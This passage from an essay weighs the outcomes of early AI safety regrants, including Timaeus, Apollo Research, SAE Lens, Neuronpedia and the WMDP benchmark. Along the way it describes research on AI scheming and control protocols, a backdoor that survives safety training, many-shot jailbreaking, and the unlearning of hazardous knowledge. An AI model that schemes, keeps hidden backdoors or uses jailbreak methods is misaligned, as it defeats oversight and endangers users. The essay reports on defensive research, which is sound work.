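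Becker gave $8,000, and Leech and another regrantor, Isaak Freeman, also contributed. Sempere put in some of his consulting earnings. The project kept the name ALERT until Kulveit insisted on a different one, and it became Sentinel. The old project would not hand over its list of volunteers willing to help in an emergency. It asked them to sign up again, and the large majority never did.

The forecasting half went well from the start. Sempere recruited forecasters who took turns leading the team each week, and he built software that searched the news and emailed them about anything urgent. The emergency half was slower. When Iran attacked Israel in 2024, the forecasters anticipated the attack a week ahead and again the day before, and part of the emergency team met during and after it. Those who met took no action but learned how to assemble faster next time. The team later grew to nine people.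 Sempere wrote in a progress report on Manifund that he was much more confident of detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than of being able to do anything about it.

That gap has widened. In November 2025, Rai Sur and Sempere's *Sentinel* (2025) reported about $700,000 in hand and spending of about $300,000 a year. Sentinel employed five part-time forecasters, and its newsletter had grown from 552 to 3,936 subscriptions in a year. But it had cut back on emergency response for lack of money, and none of the $700,000 was for that work. Sempere had once called the weekly notes a byproduct of the team's real work. By 2025 a weekly brief was Sentinel's main product, so the project counts as having changed course as well as grown.

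It's hard to tell how good the forecasts are. Sentinel reports a Brier score of 0.178, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Sentinel does better than guessing, but the score depends heavily on how difficult the questions were, as Sur and Sempere acknowledge. They also estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.035 percentage points, which nobody could check.

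The early regrants were a small part of the money Sentinel eventually raised. Sempere's later projects on the site brought in about $68,600, and most of the $700,000 must have come from elsewhere. He still credits the first grants with helping him in two ways. Having a written proposal with money behind it helped him coordinate with other interested people, and support from people he respected made him more excited about the work. This fits Becker's idea of small early grants as signals and is some of the better evidence for it, although it comes from a grateful recipient.

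### Three very small grants

Zhonghao He, a master's student at Cambridge, asked for money to connect neuroscience with interpretability. Becker gave $1,750, and other donors brought the total to $5,950. Zhonghao He had thought of submitting the work to *Nature* but decided to post a preprint first.

The paper came out in August 2024. Zhonghao He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that AI researchers should borrow a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that any system that processes information can be studied at three levels. Their example is a cash register:

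1. **Computation:** what the system does. A cash register adds numbers.
2. **Algorithm:** the steps it follows and how it represents the information. It might use decimal or binary numbers, and carry digits from one column to the next.
3. **Implementation:** the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or silicon chips.

The paper then applies the levels to deception by AI models. At the top level, a researcher would ask what deceiving achieves for the model and what would count as a lie. At the next level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and combines it with an intention to mislead. At the bottom level, they would study the circuits that do this. Zhonghao He and colleagues think interpretability research has concentrated on the bottom level and neglected the top one, which they consider perhaps the most important.

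The project delivered what it promised, but the $5,950 regrant can't have paid for much of it. The paper has 16 authors at seven universities, so the grant comes to about $370 per author. Another group also had the idea and published a paper recommending Marr's levels for interpretability while this one was being finished. Zhonghao He and colleagues cite that paper as complementary to theirs.

The grant may have mattered more to Zhonghao He's career. His 2025 CV lists it as a "Manifund Research Scholarship", followed by grants from three other funders between 2024 and 2025. But the CV also lists a 2022 graduate scholarship from Open Philanthropy, so Becker wasn't the first funder to back him. His research has since moved away from neuroscience. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people and language models could reduce the diversity of ideas by learning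 from each other. He was also one of 30 co-authors on *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which is about how AI could damage people's ability to form accurate beliefs.

Little can be known about what became of the other two grants, which were very small. Pan received $1,500 to write an explainer on CNCERT/CC, the Chinese center that coordinates responses to cybersecurity emergencies. No explainer or report seems to have appeared in public. Pan may have written it for a private audience, which would have been a sensible use of the money if the right people read it.

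The Base Rate Times may never have collected Becker's $2,500, in which case the grant can't have had much effect. The site may have needed something other than money. In comments that appear to be about this project, Sempere asked van Diemen whether more funding would lead to more work on it, and hoped he would be "a bit more ambitious".

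## Later funding: Timaeus and Apollo Research

Timaeus and Apollo Research received most of the money in the two early groups, and both later raised far more from larger funders. Manifund treats that growth as a return on its regrants, much as an investor would, and puts it at 53-fold for Timaeus and about tenfold for Apollo. The larger funders publish many of their grants, so readers can check most of the sums behind these figures.

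### Timaeus before the merger

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues wanted to spend six months testing an idea they called developmental interpretability. They suspected that neural networks gain much of their internal structure in sudden shifts during training, known as phase transitions. Detecting these shifts might make it easier to work out what a finished network was doing. The team planned to look for them in models that researchers already understood fairly well, then decide whether the idea was worth pursuing.

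In their Manifund proposal, they reported no other funding so far, but they had already sent similar, broader requests to SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, another program that Tallinn mainly financed. Four regrantors gave $143,200. Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew things about him that weren't in the proposal. When the group launched as Timaeus in October 2023, it could already have used another $500,000, and it hoped to raise $1–5 million in the second quarter of 2024.

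SFF's money came later that fall. Manifund's 2026 post gives the amount as $455,000, but Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, gives $500,000. The table of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) confirms Manifund's figure. Timaeus received $426,000 through SFF's own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed, or $455,400 in all. Richardson's figure is probably rounded. The table also lists a separate grant of $50,900 for another developmental interpretability project, under the name Carroll. Including it would bring the total to about $506,000.

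The next large sums came from Coefficient Giving. Manifund reports two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Coefficient Giving's grants, records two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025. Together, these are presumably the $1.5 million grant that Manifund reports. No funder's record of the $2 million grant has been found, so that figure depends on Manifund's account. Timaeus also received some money from SFF and through Manifund in 2024, and grants from the UK's AI Security Institute.

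### Resolution and the $160 million grant

In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the institute's alignment team started a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later, the founders renamed it Resolution because a friend of theirs had just launched a startup called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

Four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus: Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three, Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute. Irving had been its chief scientist, and Resolution's research directors report to him.

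The two teams expected their work to fit together. Timaeus studies how models learn, which might show when in training their behavior is easiest to change but can't show what that behavior should be. The institute's team worked on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), which might help determine what the behavior should be. Another reason for forming one large organization was that the founders thought it could raise money more easily than several small ones.

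They hoped to raise $100–150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving alone gave them $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, and confirmed it six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution says $108 million of this is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The guaranteed money includes a small budget for the group, which itself began with regrants, to make grants to other researchers.

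| Year | Funder | Amount | Source for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | Richardson |
| 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed | $455,400 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| January 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $1,557,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million | Manifund |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Resolution |

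### How Manifund calculates a 53-fold return

Manifund would like donors to be able to hold "impact equity", a share of the credit for a project's good effects. Early donors could then sell their shares to later ones and spend the proceeds on new projects. No such shares in Timaeus exist, but Manifund estimates what the regrantors' stake would have been worth:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 from all sources.
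2. Resolution raised $160 million in 2026. Crediting 20 percent of that to Timaeus gives $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund gives as its whole regranting budget to date.

Manifund explicitly assumes that all the donations in a year form one funding round and that Timaeus sells the same share of its equity each year. If that share were 20 percent, the $599,700 donated in 2023 would value Timaeus at about $3 million, and the $32 million provided in 2026 would value it at $160 million, or 53 times as much. Any other constant share gives the same multiple.

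The arithmetic is correct, but it includes the conditional $52 million, which Resolution does not yet have. With only the $108 million base, Timaeus's 20 percent is $21.6 million and the return is 36-fold. The regrantors' stake is then worth about $5.15 million, roughly the same as the whole regranting budget.

Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a startup issues new shares to raise money, everyone who already owns shares is left with a smaller part of the company. At one round a year, Timaeus had three more rounds after 2023. If it sold 20 percent in each, the regrantors would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of their original share. This roughly halves the results:

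| Money counted | Return | Value of stake | Return after dilution | Value after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full $160 million | 53-fold | $7.6 million | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| $108 million base | 36-fold | $5.15 million | 18-fold | $2.6 million |

The assumption that each round sells the same share is doubtful for 2026, because Coefficient Giving is paying for everything Resolution does. An investor who funded all of a company's work would expect to own a lot of the company. If the 2026 round had sold half of Timaeus's equity instead of a fifth, the full grant would imply that Timaeus was worth $64 million. After dilution, the regrantors' stake would be worth just under $1 million, about seven times what they paid.

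The other uncertain input is the 20 percent credited to Timaeus. Manifund calls this conservative because about half the founding team came from Timaeus, but says Irving may deserve much of the credit. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) supports that view, describing Resolution as a new organization led by Irving without mentioning Timaeus. At 10 percent, Manifund's method gives a 27-fold return before dilution, and at 50 percent it gives 133-fold. There is no good way to choose between these figures because nobody knows how much Coefficient Giving would have offered either team alone.

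Manifund simplifies by treating 2023 as a single funding round, which probably undervalues its regrants. The regrantors committed money when Timaeus had no other research funding, and SFF followed some months later. In a startup, the first investors would usually have paid less per share than the next ones, but a single round gives both the same price.

Still, nearly all of the return comes from the merger. Even if both of the 2025 grants that Manifund reports are counted, they add up to $3.5 million, about six times what Timaeus raised in 2023. That growth is impressive for a small research group, but it would not have paid back the regranting budget.

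### Why a large grant is not a high valuation

The comparison with startups has a more basic problem than its inputs. Investors buy shares because they expect profits, so the price reflects what they think the company is worth, whereas a grant covers a project's costs. Resolution plans to offer salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, and to buy a lot of computing power. If it could do the same research for half the money, it would need a smaller grant, and by Manifund's method the early donors would have earned a lower return.

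Grants have also become much larger across the field. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be at least a sixfold rise in two years. An investor whose shares rose 53-fold while the market rose sixfold would have beaten the market by a factor of about nine.

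The amount of money raised is even weaker evidence of impact. Resolution has barely begun, and it describes its research as a set of bets that could all fail. Coefficient Giving writes that its goal "isn't to move money", though it treats its rising totals as a sign that it is finding more good opportunities.

The calculation also doesn't show who caused the growth. SFF provided about three quarters of the money Timaeus raised in 2023, so by the same method its grant would now be worth about $24 million. Both funders can report a 53-fold return. But if the SFF grant alone would have been enough to get Timaeus to the merger, the regrants added much less than $7.6 million in value, even by Manifund's measure.

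A reader of the forum copy of Manifund (2026) suggested a simpler scheme than a market in impact. When a large funder backs a group that a small funder has already supported, part of the new money would repay the small funder. In the reader's example, a group receives $50,000 from a small funder and later $500,000 from Coefficient Giving, and $50,000 of the later grant goes to the small funder. Under that rule, the regrantors would have recovered $143,200 from the later grants to Timaeus, enough to make similar grants again. The rule would also reduce funder chicken, since a small funder would no longer lose money by funding something a large one was about to support. Manifund replied that SFF already does something similar with its speculation grants, which it makes before a funding round is finished.

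### What the first grant to Timaeus changed

Richardson quotes Hoogland as saying that the regrants were the group's first funding for research and let it start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Hoogland was also "pretty sure" that they played a significant role in getting later funding from SFF and others, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why.

Richardson, writing for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding without the regrants. He credited them with getting Timaeus started several months sooner and making it more financially secure.

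The claim about timing is plausible. The regrantors committed their money in August 2023, and the SFF grant followed that fall. Lightspeed paid its grants in two stages, and Timaeus got nothing in the first. Without the regrants, the group would probably have had to wait a few months or find another way to cover its costs.

The claim that the regrants helped win the SFF grant is harder to judge. The team had already applied to SFF when it posted its Manifund proposal, so the regrants didn't lead it to apply. SFF may also have already known of the group. SFF's table for the same round includes a $20,000 speculation grant to the organizers of a summit on singular learning theory, and Hoogland's team had run such a summit earlier that year. If that grant went to his team, it would also explain why Hoogland called the regrants the first funding "for research" and not simply the first funding.

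On the other hand, under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, a few people's opinions can matter a great deal. Each recommender estimates how valuable more money would be for each applicant, and an algorithm allocates money according to each recommender's estimates in turn. The fund says this generally favors projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, even if not all of them are. One recommender could therefore have made a large difference, whether they had read Hubinger's comments and trusted his judgment or had never seen the comments.

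If SFF would have paid regardless, the regrants let Timaeus start a few months earlier, with a budget about a third larger than SFF's money alone. Manifund thinks a few months can be very valuable, and cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. But starting three months earlier in 2023 doesn't mean being three months further ahead in 2026. Resolution's founders timed their launch partly by when AI systems became able to make real progress in theoretical research, and that date did not depend on when Timaeus began. The earlier start matters for Resolution only if it left Timaeus with better results or a stronger team by the launch. It may have, since a group that had to wait in 2023 might have lost a researcher to another job.

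The regrants would have been far more valuable if SFF had turned Timaeus down, because the team could have used the six months to produce results and apply again. Nobody could rule out a rejection in August 2023, so spending $143,200 to insure against one was sensible regardless of what SFF later decided.

### Apollo Research already had about $2 million

Apollo was in a much stronger financial position when it turned to Manifund. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. SFF had given a speculation grant of $490,000, and other donors had given a little under $200,000. Apollo had enough to pay its existing team of six technical staff and a chief operating officer for about a year.

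Apollo Research wanted to grow faster than this allowed. In *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it asked regrantors for about $600,000 to pay three more researchers, at $150,000 to $250,000 each per year, including computing and other costs. The researchers would test models for deception and work on interpretability.

Manifund's Chen had heard almost nothing but praise for Apollo, but he listed reasons not to fund it in full. He expected SFF and Lightspeed to give it more money soon, and he thought regrantors might do more good by giving smaller sums to people and groups who had no funding yet. He also wondered whether Apollo could find and manage so many new people.

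Apollo replied that it had seen funder chicken firsthand. So many people liked the project that several funders had assumed someone else had already covered its needs, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. Abramovitch didn't understand why Open Philanthropy and SFF hadn't paid for everything. One of his guesses was that they were saving their own money and letting others give instead.

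Regrantors eventually gave Apollo Research $335,000, enough to pay one or two researchers for a year. Tristan Hume gave $200,000 and Hubinger gave $100,000, after agreeing on a joint total. As with Timaeus, Hubinger had mentored the founder, Marius Hobbhahn, so his grants to both of the program's best-known successes drew on personal knowledge.

Chen was right about the other funders. In the same half of 2023, Lightspeed gave Apollo $277,169 and another of Tallinn's funding vehicles gave $115,331. These two grants totaled $392,500, more than all the regrants together, and could have paid for the same hires. Adding the speculation grant brings the total to $882,500, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The regrants made up about 11 or 12 percent of what Apollo is known to have raised that year.

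The case that the regrants made a difference is therefore weaker for Apollo than for Timaeus. Apollo already had staff and could pay them. The regrants probably let it hire one or two people some months sooner, or one or two more than it otherwise would have. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes this grant as less exciting than some others for the same reason, though it still calls the money a significant fraction of Apollo's early funding.

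### Apollo's growth from eight people to about forty

When Hubinger made his grant, he worried that Apollo might expand too quickly and that, as a small outside group, it might not get access to the most advanced models. He also wondered whether its staff would do more good at the large AI companies.

Access was less of a problem than he feared. By December 2024, Apollo was testing models for frontier AI companies before release and advising the companies on their safety policies (Apollo Research, 2024). It had come to focus mainly on scheming, and Manifund credits it with the first empirical tests for it. Apollo planned to test control protocols next. These are safeguards meant to limit the harm a model can do even if it is scheming skillfully.

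Apollo Research gained more access to AI companies in 2026 through a pilot with OpenAI, in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Its November report on the pilot appears on its website alongside the *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). Outside evaluators usually see only a finished model, which Apollo Research argues is too late because some recent incidents began much earlier in a model's development.

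Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents and a governance team that works on how people might lose control of AI. One of Apollo's staff led the chapter on that subject in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By May 2026, Apollo had an office in San Francisco as well as London. Manifund puts Apollo's staff at about forty, up from eight at its launch in May 2023.

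Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo Research another $2,178,700, according to *Apollo Research — General Support*. Two years after the regrants, that second grant would have been a better guide to how Apollo was doing than Manifund's project page. Apollo posted a link to a first-year report that covered the work the regrants had funded, but then forgot about the Manifund project for a long time. It closed the project much later with a link to a general report.

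### Apollo's seed round and the tenfold estimate

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. Until then it had worked under Rethink Priorities, a charity that handled its legal and financial affairs. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its testing was growing too quickly for a nonprofit to meet. The company would also sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with those that write code.

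In its 2023 Manifund proposal, Apollo had told donors that it planned to become such a company within a year and might take private investment. Abramovitch supported the grant, although he preferred that Apollo remain a nonprofit. The change took about two and a half years. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who is allowed to put that mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI.

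Apollo raised money from investors at the same time. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take. Apollo did not publish the size of the round, but Manifund estimates it at about $20 million and concludes that the regrants earned a roughly tenfold return.

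The $20 million is a guess, and even if it is right, the return is less than ten times by the method Manifund used for Timaeus, which divides the later round by everything raised in the first year. Apollo raised between $2.75 million and $2.95 million in 2023, including the regrants, so the return would be about seven times if the later round was $20 million, and about three and a half times if it was $10 million. Manifund seems to have divided by the $2 million that Apollo had before the regrants.

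The investment in Apollo is closer to a market price than a grant is, because the investors were buying part of a company. But $20 million would be the price of their share, not the value of the whole company, and Apollo hasn't published how large that share is. The investors may also have been paying mainly for the monitoring business, which barely resembles what regrantors supported in 2023. The regrantors funded a nonprofit project, so they own none of the new company.

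When the company split off, it hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and then bought it at that price. Apollo has not published the price, which is a better measure of what the donations had built, at least in commercial terms. The nonprofit intends to spend what it has left of the money on related work, such as research on scheming. Later investment therefore sent some money back to the charitable side, although not to the original donors.

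## Published research, tools and datasets

For technical projects there is a more direct check than later funding, which is to compare what the grantee promised with what came out.

### How a neural network develops in stages

A neural network starts with random settings, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The loss usually falls smoothly, which could hide the sudden shifts in structure that Timaeus was looking for. These shifts would divide training into stages. Researchers who could see the stages as they happened might notice a dangerous ability or goal while it was forming, instead of searching for it in the finished network.

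In their 2023 Manifund proposal, Hoogland and his colleagues called papers their "unit of work". They planned to finish analyzing a toy model, then study how small language models learn to continue patterns from earlier in a text. They also promised a confidential assessment of whether the research might speed up AI capabilities.

Their main tool was the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory. It measures how precisely the parameters have to be set for the network to perform as well as it does. If a network has only two parameters and both matter equally, the settings that keep its loss within a small amount ε of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If only one matters, they form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε. In general, the volume of these settings is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC, so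 the LLC is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A low LLC means that many settings work about equally well, so the solution is simple.

The theory also suggests why learning might happen in stages. After n examples, a Bayesian learner tends to favor the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the average loss per example and λ is the LLC. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 20. After 1,000 examples, the crude solution scores 569 and the accurate one 588, so the learner favors the crude one. After 2,000, the scores are 1,076 and 1,052, and the learner switches. Developers don't train real networks this way, so the theory is only an analogy for those networks and needs testing.

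Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested it on two small models. This is the paper that Farrugia-Roberts worked on instead of his literature review, under a new title. One of the models was a language model with about three million parameters. The team estimated its LLC throughout training and drew a boundary wherever the curve briefly leveled off, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in what the model could do and how it did it. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

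| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and how to use a token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | To keep track of which token came just before each one |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever followed it then |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

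The last two skills work together to help the model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text.

The other model had about 50,000 parameters and learned to work out simple mathematical relationships from examples in its prompt. It also went through five stages, with no significant change found in the last. In the third and fourth, it kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones, a change that someone watching only the loss would miss.

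The team identified a matching change for eight of the ten stages. They searched for these changes after drawing the boundaries, which weakens the evidence, because a model in training is nearly always changing in some way that a suitable measure can detect. However, repeat runs produced similar boundaries, so the stages were not just noise. Hoogland and colleagues called their evidence preliminary. They had not shown that a change in the LLC causes a change in structure, and existing theory didn't explain the stages in which the LLC fell.

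The paper appeared on schedule in February 2024, about six months after the regrants. The results only partly supported the idea that sudden shifts dominate training, because Timaeus found sharp transitions in toy models but more gradual stages in larger ones. Timaeus judged the trial a success.

Gleave, who later funded Timaeus himself, credited it with popularizing the study of how networks change during training, and noted that the research group EleutherAI had begun similar work. He admitted that he didn't understand the theory well enough to judge it, and he was wary of it because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little.

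### The four studies Timaeus proposed in 2024

Timaeus next wanted to apply the LLC to safety problems. Its proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, budgeted about $355,000 for researchers and research assistants and $55,000 for computing over eight months. Timaeus received $80,680 of the $670,000 it asked for.

With so little of the money, Timaeus went straight to the study it had scheduled last, a safety test based on a model's internal structure as well as its behavior. The team hoped to tell a model that had memorized the answers to a benchmark from one that had learned the underlying skill, even if both got the same score. It overcame what it had considered the main obstacle, estimating the LLC in models with billions of parameters, and expected to finish by March 2025. It never published the study. According to Hoogland's closing report, the project became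 less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas. One of those ideas was item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. Some of what remained went into the paper "Compressibility Measures Complexity".

The backdoor detector would have measured the LLC separately for different kinds of input. A model with a hidden trigger might process inputs containing the trigger differently, and the LLC might reveal this. Timaeus didn't build the detector, but someone else built one that worked, using a closely related measure.

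A third study began with an experiment in which Hubinger and his colleagues trained a backdoor into a language model and then tried to train it out. The model kept the bad behavior but showed it in a narrower range of situations, perhaps because training favors the simplest change that removes the visible problem. Timaeus thought the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in its theory might explain this. Its conceptual work became a position paper, "You Are What You Eat".

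*Patterning* (2026), which a major machine learning conference accepted, continued the applied work. The method starts with the generalization that developers want and looks for training data that would produce it, whereas interpretability researchers try to find out how a network generalizes from the data it was trained on. One way is to choose data that raises the LLC of an unwanted solution, which by the formula above makes a learner less likely to settle on it. In 2023 the team predicted "concrete new techniques" for alignment within two years. This paper is the closest it has come, about six months late.

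Timaeus dropped the fourth study, on many-shot jailbreaking, an attack in which someone fills a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving until the target model imitates them. Timaeus studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), on ways to draw particular behavior out of a model. These methods help with safety testing but could also help attackers search for harmful prompts.

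Hoogland attributed the changes to the funding shortfall and to priorities that shifted during the research. Two of the four studies contributed to papers and the other two had no direct results, which would be a good outcome for an eighth of the budget. But other funders paid for most of the group's work in this period, including "Compressibility Measures Complexity", so it's hard to say what the $80,680 bought beyond some extra time.

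### Joseph Bloom and SAE Lens

Bloom originally set out to study how small models trained to act in simple grid worlds represent their goals, hoping the lessons would carry over to language models. By October 2023, he and Jay Bailey had found some of a model's internal representations of its grid world and shown that they could manipulate them. With another collaborator, Bloom then studied how a language model can spell words that it never receives letter by letter.

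Bloom wrote in an update on Manifund that the work had gone slowly, that other researchers had made faster progress on language models, and that he didn't think he had "moved the needle" much. He asked Abramovitch and Mavrides whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, a new technique he compared to DNA sequencing in cell biology, and both agreed.

When a language model processes a token, it represents it as a long list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that Bloom used, has 768 of them at each layer. Each number plays a part in representing many concepts, so a researcher who examines them one at a time learns little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates this list into a more readable form:

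1. Its first half turns the 768 numbers into many thousands of new ones, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token.
2. Its second half tries to reconstruct the original 768 numbers from the few features that are active.
3. Training penalizes it both for errors in the reconstruction and for using too many features.

Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something specific. Bloom's examples included a feature for words that begin with "M" and one for phrases associated with northern England and Scotland.

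He also saw problems with the technique. A model performs worse when researchers replace its internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the reconstruction must be missing something. And because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, it may find features that are easy for people to read but don't match the concepts the model uses.

Bloom built his own software for training autoencoders, which became the SAE Lens library. He estimated that training a set of 12 autoencoders on GPT-2 Small would cost at least about $400, though larger models would cost much more.

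Manifund's 2026 appeal doesn't mention that Mavrides gave half of the money, but Bloom called Abramovitch and Mavrides "the two significant funders". He also received a Lightspeed grant for another six months, and Nanda supervised his work on autoencoders at MATS. The library therefore had several funders, but Abramovitch and Mavrides were the ones who let him change direction.

Other people now develop SAE Lens. According to Neuronpedia, David Chanin was leading the work by January 2026, and the library had reached version 6. Neuronpedia later reported that Chanin had added a test with 16,000 artificial features, which lets researchers check an autoencoder against known answers. Regrantors have also continued to support the library. Manifund's dashboard lists $7,000 from Nanda in August 2025 for SAE Lens and other projects of Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

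Sparse autoencoders, the technique that SAE Lens supports, have been less successful than the software. In a 2026 overview of interpretability, Astral Codex Ten reported that attempts to use them for practical purposes, such as detecting lies, had generally done no better than simpler methods. Judging Bloom's grant by how many people use SAE Lens would overlook these results.

### Neuronpedia, from game to research platform

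Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia as a game in which players guessed what individual neurons in GPT-2 Small responded to. The software scored each guess by using it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to various texts, then comparing those predictions with the neuron's actual responses.

Chen gave Lin $2,500 after trying a working version. He thought the site was very well made and estimated that three or four weeks of such engineering would normally cost $10,000–20,000. He was much less sure that the game would help AI safety. On the project page, Anton Makiievskyi asked why a model couldn't write the explanations itself. Lin answered that GPT-4 already did, but not very well.

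Neuronpedia's players wrote about 20,000 explanations. Lin then worked with Bloom to put Bloom's autoencoder features on the site, which added about 295,000 pages of data, far more than players could work through. He dropped the game and turned Neuronpedia into a reference site for researchers. Automatic explanations became one of its main functions. In Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin asked for $250,000 to cover a year of work. By February 9, 2024, his earlier grants had run out, and he was paying the costs himself and working more than 70 hours a week. LTFF then funded him.

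In Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, he released the code along with four terabytes of data. The large AI companies also use the platform to share their work:

- Anthropic put its circuit-tracing tools on it. These draw a graph of the internal steps that lead a model to its next token, and users had generated almost 5,000 such graphs at the time of a 2025 post by Neuronpedia.
- Google DeepMind used it for a demonstration of features related to safety in its Gemma 3 model, which Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* presents.

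Lin was still adding to the platform in August 2026, when Neuronpedia announced a new tool for running interpretability experiments.

Chen has called this one of his most prescient grants. He was right about Lin, but the money probably had little effect on what Lin did. The grant was retroactive, so it couldn't have caused the demo, and Lin was already working on the game full time with his own money. Another funder soon approved $25,000, ten times as much. Chen's money may have encouraged Lin, who still thanks Manifund as his first donor, but the later grants did far more to keep the site running.

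### The WMDP benchmark

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made a much larger grant in January 2024. Alexander Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nathaniel Li, an undergraduate there, wanted to build a test for knowledge in AI models that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems, develop ways to remove it, and share the results with the US standards agency NIST. They had requested $280,000, but Manifund had only $190,000 left for regrantors, according to Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*. Hendrycks disclosed that he would advise the project, and he is the last-named author of the resulting paper.

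The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of the background knowledge a person would need before learning the dangerous parts. It doesn't test the dangerous knowledge directly because publishing those questions would itself be dangerous. A model that does poorly on the background questions would probably also do poorly on questions about the dangerous parts.

Academics and technical consultants developed the questions in the WMDP benchmark at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Experts flagged any that seemed sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers reviewed the dataset under American export rules. It had 4,157 questions when the Center for AI Safety announced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and the current version has 3,668. Over half of those are about cybersecurity, about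 a third are about biology, and 408 are about chemistry.

The team also tested an unlearning method, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. They called the first version CUT and a later version RMU. CUT compares a model's internal activity when it is told it is a novice in a subject with its activity when it is told it is an expert. It then retrains the model so that its activity on hazardous text shifts toward the novice pattern, while penalizing any change in how it processes ordinary text.

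The table shows the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly before and after unlearning. Guessing would give 25 percent.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

After unlearning, both models scored little better than guessing on the hazardous subjects and lost little general knowledge. Three older methods the team tried on Zephyr-7B were less effective or did more damage. The team also withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Each model scored similarly on these and the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to work fairly well as a proxy, at least for biology.

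Li and colleagues found that the method also removed much of the models' harmless knowledge of virology and computer security, so it was less precise than the averages suggest. They used only two prompts, one from each subject, to test whether an attacker could recover the lost knowledge. The attack failed on both.

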